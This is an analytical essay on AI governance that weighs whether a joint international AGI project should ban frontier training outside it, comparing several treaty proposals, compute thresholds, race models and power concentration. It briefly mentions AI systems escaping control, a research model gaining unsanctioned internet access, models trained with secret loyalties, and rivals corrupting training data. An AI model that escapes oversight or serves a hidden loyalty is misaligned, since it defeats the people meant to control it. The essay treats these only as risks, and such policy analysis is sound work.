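# Should members of a joint international AGI project ban frontier AI development outside it?

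## What would an outside ban prohibit, and who has proposed one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. A handful of private companies, the leading ones American, are trying to build it. Several researchers and campaign groups think governments should instead build it through a joint project that they would sponsor and oversee. Some of these proposals include an outside ban, under which the participating governments would forbid anyone outside the project to train the most advanced AI models on their territory, or would allow it only with the project's permission.

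Most proposals define the forbidden activity by the size of a training run. Training produces an AI model by using specialised chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A frontier training run is one at or beyond the most advanced level so far. Developers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, and a compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) attributes the popularity of this measure to two facts. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and computation needs physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can detect and count it. The paper also records a disagreement over whether the total should cover only the main training phase, or also the later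 refinement of the model and the computation used to run it. A treaty would have to settle this, because a developer could otherwise stop the main phase just short of the limit and put the remaining effort into refinement.

Few organisations can pay for frontier training runs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, on chip clusters costing $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion respectively. It estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A ban's reach therefore depends above all on whether the United States is a member, however the ban is worded.

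### The project and the ban are separate decisions

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) distinguishes a joint government AGI project from a ban on building AGI outside it. He prefers to leave AGI to companies whose shares investors anywhere could buy, and compares this with two government-run alternatives, one modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the other on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite communications network. He observes that none of these models would remove competitors by itself. Under a "CERN for AGI", the companies would stay in business and powerful countries would still have reasons to run national projects. Bostrom doubts that any currently feasible version would be big enough to take a commanding lead. A monopoly would also need a binding agreement in which every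 capable state gave up its own project and prohibited private ones.

A government could also ban frontier development outside a single private company. In Bostrom's sketch, the United States makes frontier work illegal without a licence and gives the only licence to one corporation. It then presses other countries to ban their own competitors, or uses its influence over the chip supply chain to hold them back. So whether to allow only one developer is a separate question from whether governments should own it or run a joint project.

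The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is a case of the latter. It would have mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", pool their chips, researchers and data to reach the frontier without the United States or China. A ban on the members' own territory would do little to help them catch up, because the developers they worry about are elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something close to the reverse, a treaty with rules but no privileged developer. Above a compute threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company governance, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Both designs leave outside developers in place, while the designs that follow would either remove them or let them operate only on the project's terms.

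### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, gives the most concrete design that includes both a project and a ban, along with a plain-English draft treaty. MacAskill defines AGI more strictly than many people do, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join later. Other countries could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. Companies worth over $1 trillion could also buy equity, but they wouldn't get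 votes.

MacAskill words the ban in three ways, which would restrict companies differently. In his summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In his section on development, they agree to stop training frontier models *for AI R&D*, the research and engineering that produces better AI. The draft treaty turns this into a licensing scheme. Members would train a model above 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved, and only under oversight to verify that they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI R&D. A company could therefore still train a very large model for drug discovery, for example, if it got permission and accepted the oversight.

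The project could move the threshold as algorithms improved. Forethought's list of major decisions, which require a two-thirds majority, includes neither moving the threshold nor approving a run. Presumably both would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself.

The project would contract the work to one or more existing companies; MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Under the ban, a company that won a contract would get a bigger budget and a protected position, while its rivals would need permission to continue their current work.

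The larger runs are also a partial substitute for the ban. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI development "de facto or de jure", and a project far enough ahead would have a de facto monopoly without forbidding anything. Whether governments could afford such a lead is unclear, because cost estimates differ widely. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, with costs growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and extending that growth gives roughly $40 billion in 2030. A run ten times larger would then cost $400 billion, compared with $10 trillion on Forethought's estimate. The lower figure would be a very large public programme, but no coalition could afford the higher one. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the project would have to rely much more on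 the legal ban.

The draft treaty would formally bind only members, but it would also pressure other countries to observe the same limit. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. Such a country would receive a fraction of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI-derived products, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would get none of this, and members would exclude it from all AI-related trade. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips only as a benefit of membership, which suggests that even non-members in good standing could not buy them.

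MacAskill presents all this as tentative. He writes that the specifics are almost certainly off and that he does not plan to pursue this research further. He offers the detail so that others can criticise it and so that a worked-out version exists if political sentiment shifts suddenly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises his 2025 companion report on Intelsat, written with Rose Hadshar, as covering how to design an international project if there is going to be one. That leaves open whether centralising is a good idea.

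### MAGIC and its relatives

Earlier proposals to reserve frontier work for an international body were stricter than MacAskill's treaty. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would impose a moratorium on all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. They would enforce this by requiring cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to block larger ones. Over the longer term, they would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports to states that did not sign or did not comply.

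A footnote splits the rule into two levels. Developers would face national monitoring, reporting and audits above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and training would be prohibited by default above a higher "Horizon Threshold". *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which first circulated before the British AI safety summit of 2023, calls these levels the "danger threshold" and the "moratorium threshold". Between them, a company would have to give a regulator certified by MAGIC affirmative evidence that its system was safe before going ahead. Only MAGIC could proceed past the moratorium threshold. Nothing would change below the danger threshold, where Miotti expects the vast majority of AI work to stay.

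MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both reserve frontier development for a project, but for different purposes. MacAskill's project would build bigger models than anyone else and use its lead to slow down at the dangerous moments. MAGIC would start with models at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it could not. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, do not want the most powerful models as soon as possible, and a laboratory this cautious would fall behind without a moratorium. The ban is therefore essential to MAGIC but not to Intelsat for AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues nevertheless set aside both its political feasibility and the legal rules needed to enforce it, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoria.

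In 2024 Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, developed the idea into a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. In the plan's first phase, individual countries would pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, for 20 years. The laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape the environment they run in. They would also require models to be bounded and predictable, and require a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators could halt training runs, revoke licences and in extreme cases dissolve companies. The second phase would create international institutions, including a shared research project called GUARD. A country that adopted only the first phase would have a ban but no joint project.

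Other designs sort AI into tiers and reserve one for the joint laboratory. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) would leave low-risk AI alone, license riskier systems under common standards, and allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab. They would bar everyone, including the lab, from AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. Their rule also covers running such systems, so a company could not avoid it by obtaining a finished model elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that sets similar tiers by FLOP. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could go above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25.

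| Proposal | Members | Prohibition outside the project | Threshold | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states, others by invitation | Large runs without the project's approval and oversight | 10^27 FLOP, adjustable | The project, with exclusion from AI trade as the penalty for non-members |
| MAGIC | Open to all states | All runs above the upper threshold | 10^24 FLOP, adjustable | National governments through cloud providers, with mutual verification |
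| *A Narrow Path* | Single countries first, then treaty parties | AI that improves AI; escape-capable systems; unlicensed large models | Licence above a set size | National regulators, later an international system |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Parties to a protocol | Developing or running very high-risk AI | A level of risk, with no FLOP figure | An international agency |

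### What the thresholds would catch

An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used for comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. By rough arithmetic, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, MAGIC's limit, in about a month. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 chips, would pass that limit in little more than a day if its chips matched H100s, but it would need over three years to reach 10^27, which is a thousand times higher.

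On figures for October 2025, a ban at MacAskill's threshold would have applied only to a few American companies and perhaps a Chinese one. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States then had AI computing capacity equivalent to 79,000 H100s. All of it together would have needed about a year to complete one run of 10^27 FLOP. The American total, equivalent to about 1.08 million H100s, would have needed less than a month. The number of developers covered will have grown since, as it will under any fixed threshold, because spending on computing is rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that spending on the leading cluster will roughly double every year.

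Existing law sits between the two. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act treats models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, while President Biden's executive order of 2023 set reporting duties at 10^26. Those laws ask for paperwork and precautions. MAGIC would have prohibited models at a tenth of the European figure, and Miotti described its limit as around the size of ChatGPT. Applied today, it would rule out ordinary commercial products, and would need either a much higher number or a willingness to shut down a large part of the existing industry. (The number also appears, as a strict upper limit, in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to stop everyone.)

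Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from less computation. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC lower the threshold over time. That would keep dangerous models under the ban, but it would also extend the ban to smaller developers every year, including some that inspectors previously had no reason to visit.

### A narrower ban

MacAskill objects that all of these designs, including the broader wording of his own, would stop useful AI along with dangerous AI, because they ban every large training run. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he suggests that the project's monopoly should cover only runs that both exceed a high compute threshold and aim at AI that can either meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as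 engineered pathogens. Everything else would stay open to private companies, and governments would subsidise capabilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements.

He singles out AI R&D because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from it. Once AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, progress could become extremely fast, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Controllable systems could then give way to uncontrollable ones before anyone had time to react, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. If he is right, blocking this one ability would remove much of the danger while restricting much less AI development. Companies would also find it easier to accept, since they could keep doing cutting-edge work and selling it.

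Forethought describes two ways to write the rule. The first would require companies to get permission for any training run above the threshold. They would get it if they were trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI R&D. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI takes this approach. The second would require no permits but would make it a crime to build a system above the threshold that meaningfully improved that automation. MacAskill calls the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Under either, he expects the rule to affect so few companies that they could realistically be supervised closely, through periodic audits during training or supervisors from the project on a company's staff.

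The difficulty is deciding which systems to ban. A reader of MacAskill's note asked him what would count as AI that can meaningfully do AI R&D, which the note doesn't define. He argues that no definition is needed, because the law punishes financial fraud without specifying every form it can take. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fraud case usually concerns something already done, to victims who can describe it. An inspector halfway through a training run has to judge what an unfinished system will be able to do, and whether its makers meant it to.

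Intent is especially hard to judge here because much of AI research is programming. People write the training code, work out why a job on thousands of chips has stalled, build tests and analyse the results. A model that can complete a long software project will help with all of this, even if its developer only wanted to sell it to banks. Choosing which experiments to run may be more separable, and an inspector could plausibly catch a company that trained a model on its own research records to teach it that judgement. But a rule confined to research judgement would allow systems that do most of the engineering, while a rule that also covered engineering would amount to a ban on better coding models. Those models are among the products companies most want to sell, so the broader rule would lose much of the industry support that MacAskill hopes for.

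*A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on AI that improves AI. The ban applies only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and exempts software that people write by hand. This spares ordinary programming tools, but the ban still covers every large language model in use, because developers produce all of them through optimisation.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed American framework, points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so measurement could not currently settle where the line falls. The Institute for Progress would instead base its thresholds on automated AI R&D *activities*, and push companies that crossed them to shift resources into applications or safety research. These activities are probably easier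 to observe than a model's capabilities, since they show up in how a company uses its chips and staff. But a model capable of the forbidden activities would already exist, and anyone who stole its weights could use it for them.

MacAskill also concedes that the list of prohibited abilities might miss a dangerous one, and that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model (train it a little further) into a prohibited one. He would accept somewhat more danger from both in exchange for the helpful capabilities. His claim that companies would have only weak incentives to cheat is less convincing. They could make good money from AI that cannot do research, and they would risk severe penalties if they cheated, but by his own account the forbidden ability is what turns a small lead into a decisive advantage.

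The permit version of his ban works better than the other when it is hard to say exactly which abilities are forbidden, because the project would judge each proposed run instead of defining the forbidden ability in advance. In practice, the project's governors would then decide the scope of the ban, and the companies applying to them would be competitors of the project's own contractor.

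## Would an outside ban reduce dangerous racing?

A developer with a competitor three months behind can pause for only three months before it loses first place, so it will hesitate to stop for safety work that might take a year. An outside ban would remove such competitors inside the member states. The joint project would then have a longer lead, so it could slow down when doing so matters most. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, places that period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is especially valuable. The project could also choose which abilities to develop first. Forethought wants this because human thinking won't speed up along with AI, so officials would need AI that helps them reason and decide before the fastest changes arrive. Members would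 also have one set of frontier model weights to guard instead of several.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for the winner and finds that, without a ban, fear of a catastrophe can fail to restrain developers, however large the catastrophe. A developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway faces the shared catastrophe whether or not it waits, so the catastrophe gives it little reason to wait.

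### A race with one team and with two

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the outcome depends on capability and the less a team can improve its chances by reducing safety.

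Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them start from the same s. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

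s = µ / (en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

With two teams and µ = e = 1, both choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The paper doesn't cover a single team, but its assumptions imply that a lone team would choose s = 1, because it gains nothing by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

Removing the last rival reduces the risk most. If five Western companies and one Chinese company are racing, and an outside ban replaces the five with one project, the risk falls from 83% to 50% on the same assumptions. Removing the Chinese rival as well would reduce it to zero.

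The ban's effect also depends on enmity. At e = 0.5, six teams produce a 67% risk and two teams produce none, so a ban that left only the coalition and China racing would eliminate the risk. But if the ban convinced China that the coalition wanted to dominate it, and enmity rose to 1, the risk would fall only to 50%.

Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. When both capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), so a team that knows it is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. This is a problem for plans that rely on inspections, which would show each side how close the race is. But inspections also make it possible to agree on restraint, which the calculation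 rules out by assuming that each team chooses alone.

The model leaves out regulators, theft and attacks on rivals. Each team sets its safety level once, so nobody can race early and pause later, as the joint project is supposed to do. The lone team is perfectly safe only because total safety is possible and its only downside is lost speed. A real monopoly could be careless or overconfident, or its governments could tell it to hurry. So the percentages mean little by themselves, but the last rival and enmity would probably still be important in a more realistic model.

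### Competition among the members' own companies

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but doubt that the reduction would be large. Governments could instead require every company to run the same tests and take the same precautions, so that none would fall behind by complying. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They can look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. And a monopoly wouldn't end competition entirely, because teams inside the project could race each other.

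Companies may not compete much on safety. A reader commenting on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* had seen no such competition over the previous year. The reader said companies had shared little safety research that applied to their products, and that a company that solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) would have to give competitors valuable secrets to make everyone safe.

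The same reader argued that extra projects are dangerous even if nobody hurries, because each is another chance to build an AI that escapes control. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. One of the paper's authors replied that each project is also another chance to find a solution, or to produce evidence of danger that persuades everyone else to be careful. He thought this benefit would far outweigh the added risk for the next few years, but that the balance could reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons capable of ending the world. If he is right, a ban would need to be in place by the time the balance reverses, but starting it too early would remove useful competitors.

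He uses "centralised" to mean that only one project does the main phase of training, and he doesn't count rules under which an authority must approve other developers' runs. Hadshar and Davidson list approval by a central body as a good way to govern *several* projects. The permit version of MacAskill's outside ban is close to this, so their doubts about monopoly apply much more to MAGIC, which would allow no other frontier developer, than to the permit version. One difference is that under MacAskill's treaty, the body that grants the permits also runs the leading project.

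Two pauses in 2026 give some evidence of how far competition prevents caution. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its rivals kept working during both pauses. So a leading company will sometimes stop without a ban. But it can probably lose two weeks without serious harm, and the argument for a ban is about pauses of months or years, for which these episodes provide little evidence.

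Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay *We must pace the frontier* appeared the same month, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A government mandate might remove the risk, because companies don't make an agreement with each other merely by obeying the same law. An outside ban would be one such mandate, but a law requiring every frontier developer to pause under stated conditions would have the same legal effect and leave the companies in business.

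Most of this analysis concerns a project under the US government. Hadshar and Davidson mostly equate "Western" with American, because they count Google DeepMind as effectively an American company and expect no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. They think that if serious developers were spread over more countries, centralising would bring larger benefits, because racing is harder to regulate across borders, but also larger harms, because it would concentrate more power. For now, the United States could regulate nearly all the companies by itself. Its allies would mainly guarantee that a company couldn't escape American rules by moving to London or Tokyo.

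### Guarding one set of weights

A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that its model weights would be less likely to leak. Creating the project would signal to China that the United States considered AGI decisive, and China might respond with earlier and more serious attacks before the defences were ready. The project might also be very large, and a spy would have more people to recruit in a crash programme with 1,000 employees than in three companies with 100 each.

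The obvious reply is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. If three companies hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project would be the worse choice only if its own chance of theft were higher than that. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the weakest company may still be secure enough if the government either provides strong protection to all of them or makes it a condition of operating.

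Whether one project can keep its weights secure probably depends on who tries to steal them. Hadshar and Davidson think one project is more likely to keep weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that security against the most capable states is implausible, because it could take years of extreme focus and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. If that is right, a ban does little to protect the lead over China, because China could steal the project's weights and catch up at once. A multinational project would be harder to secure than a national one, since it would employ people from many countries and depend on the vetting and counterintelligence of all those countries.

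### States outside the project

China matters most here because a Western ban can't remove it as a rival. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A ban on American and allied companies would not by itself lengthen that lead. It would only let the project use the whole lead, whereas a company today has to worry about closer competitors.

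The project might extend its lead by pooling the members' chips. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this could reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead can slow down later with less risk of being overtaken. But China might centralise its own effort in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the West back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the project. And if governments had presented it to voters as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. A multinational project shares all these problems, although partners who joined for safety reasons might make a pause easier to defend.

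*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. It disputes the common view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead calls it a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a trust dilemma, reliable inspection could be enough to stop the race. A coalition that bans its own companies while building AGI as fast as it can would give China no evidence of restraint, because the ban doesn't apply to the coalition's own project, the one developer China fears.

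China could also sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state seeking a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to leave its rivals at its mercy, should expect this response, because it might lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate them. Rivals could begin by spying, then use well-placed or extorted insiders to corrupt training data, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it still wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and consider it already the default situation.

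The paper is about an American "Manhattan Project" and mentions an international "CERN for AI" only as a variant that has interested policymakers less. But its reasoning applies almost unchanged to a coalition without China. Beijing would have little reason to be less afraid of American-led superintelligence just because Canada and the Netherlands owned shares in it. MacAskill's treaty would include a promise to non-members that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But that promise isn't worth much unless non-members can check and enforce it, because the project will soon be able to break it without consequences. The outside ban would also make sabotage more effective. If China disabled one of several American companies today, the others would continue, but a strict ban would leave no other companies to do so.

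If China were a member, with its own inspectors and a share of the results, it would have much less reason to attack. The outside ban would then cover both leading countries and so remove the last major rival, the step that brought the largest gain in the race model. Russia would still have reason to worry, and Chinese staff inside the project would be well placed to sabotage it if relations broke down. Hendrycks and colleagues end by hoping for something similar, with states slowly developing superintelligence together during a period of economic growth and détente, under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits.

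Critics dispute whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace until then. Katzke and Futerman start from nearly the same premises but argue that war could follow, because a state might launch a limited strike in the hope of containing the conflict. Such a strike could involve cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Other critics doubt that states could monitor each other's work well enough for the threat to be effective. Developers can increasingly spread training over many sites, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

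One proposal from 2026 tries to fix this by sharing the means of deterrence among many states. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing in a few facilities far from cities, where members could watch it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely, and states with the necessary weapons could still destroy the facilities if someone captured the organisation. This would give small countries real power over the project and make its stated intentions easier to believe. But it would let a minority stop the work to win an unrelated dispute. The great powers would also have to hand over control of most of their chips before the plan could work, so it does little to help them trust each other initially.

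### Is the project itself too dangerous?

Even if China joins the project, any ban that exempts the project is open to an objection. Governments would forbid frontier training because nobody knows how to do it safely, and an international body wouldn't know either. If the compute threshold is low enough that runs above it might be harmless, countries will want their own exemptions. If it is high enough that runs above it might be catastrophic, the project shouldn't attempt them either.

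MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would bind governments as well as companies. The United States and China would lead it, and each would have a veto. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing one further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the draft has no exemption for a joint AGI laboratory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members could take narrow cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed, which would place rules on the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

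Supporters of a joint project can reply that the danger of a training run depends partly on who runs it and how much pressure they are under. In the race model, the same team with the same capability chooses full safety when it has no rivals and half as much when it has one. A joint project could test each model thoroughly before building the next, and under the MAGIC proposal it would stop if it couldn't make its models provably safe. The project's researchers would also have advanced models to study, which may be necessary for learning to control them.

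A complete halt has risks too. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level at which MIRI would monitor a training run. MIRI therefore wants to restrict AI research as well, possibly for decades. It concedes that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A joint project would put them in a better position if the halt failed.

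The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous a careful project would be. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, while MIRI regards even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the risk near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can currently show that a frontier project meets a standard anywhere near that strict, however much time the project has.

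MIRI could accept a joint project later. Its possible conditions for lifting its restrictions include a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution, along with an alignment field with years of demonstrated success. Supporters of an immediate project think researchers will need frontier models to achieve that success. MIRI answers that early AGI systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and so may be little help in solving alignment. The supporters' argument is stronger for a cautious project like MAGIC than for one that has to train the world's largest model to keep its lead.

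## Would an outside ban give one project too much power?

A long lead would let a joint project slow down safely, but it would also give the project power over everyone without comparable AI. Hadshar and Davidson treat this as the main argument against merging Western AGI development into one project, and they describe several ways the merger would concentrate power. An outside ban would bring about most of these directly, because it would remove the project's competitors.

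First, nobody would be well placed to expose misconduct by the project. Rival companies have the expertise and the commercial motive to find faults in each other's systems. Under a ban, most of the remaining experts would work for the project or depend on it for access to frontier systems.

A monopoly would also have less reason to share its best AI. Competition pushes companies to sell better products to more people, sooner and at lower prices. A single project could keep its strongest models for itself, which would widen the gap between the AI available to insiders and to everyone else just as models became able to do the most important kinds of work.

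A single project would also work more closely with the government than any of several projects could, because officials have limited time and there is only one president. It would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to check the other. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a worrying precedent. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

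The worst case is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve everyone but its makers have trained it to advance the interests of a few people. Under a ban, fewer independent experts would be able to find it. A coup usually needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, so a small group that controlled the AI would need far fewer people to cooperate.

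Rules could reduce all of these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell them, and banning the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also proposes specialised auditors beyond normal government oversight, and a plan for responding to internal power grabs. But a monopoly wouldn't lose business to competitors by withholding access, so it would sell access only because a policy required it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring such policies once it was powerful enough, and say they have seen no plan that answers this well.

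How much a ban would concentrate power depends on what would happen without one. If one company pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, its competitors would stop being a check on it even without a ban. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Governments could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms).

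### Two tentative verdicts

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising is probably net bad because it would concentrate power, though they stress their uncertainty. MacAskill, their colleague at Forethought, tentatively thinks a multinational project is the best feasible option.

Hadshar and Davidson differ from MacAskill largely because they compare different options. Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project, in practice an American one, with several regulated companies. When MacAskill considers those companies as the alternative, power concentration is among his main hesitations. But he thinks that if governments do create a multinational project, the likely alternative will have been a project run by the US government alone. He explains this in Wiblin's 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, where he admits to "a huge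 tension" between his design and his worries about power grabs. Someone could consistently prefer several companies to a single project and still prefer a project with nine governments to a project with one.

MacAskill has also moved somewhat towards his colleagues. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the same proposal, he writes that he has become more hesitant since first drafting it. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, either of which would make a monopoly less useful.

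His main argument for a coalition is that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 0.03%. He also expects the partners to make this outcome less likely. Governments that jointly write the principles an AI must follow would all want it to refuse to help an American president seize power, which would benefit American democracy too.

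The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. Whether the members that stay democratic can restrain one that becomes authoritarian matters more than whether every member does. If the United States has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, adding eight partners doesn't change that chance, except through whatever they managed to write into the AI beforehand. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), which criticises a different plan for a consortium of governments, expresses doubt that democracies other than the United States would have any real say.

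History gives some support to that doubt. In the August 2025 version of his paper, Bostrom notes that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full atomic cooperation after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. Congress cut Britain off in 1946 anyway, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. Under an outside ban, a partner in Britain's position would be worse off, since it would have given up its own frontier developers years earlier.

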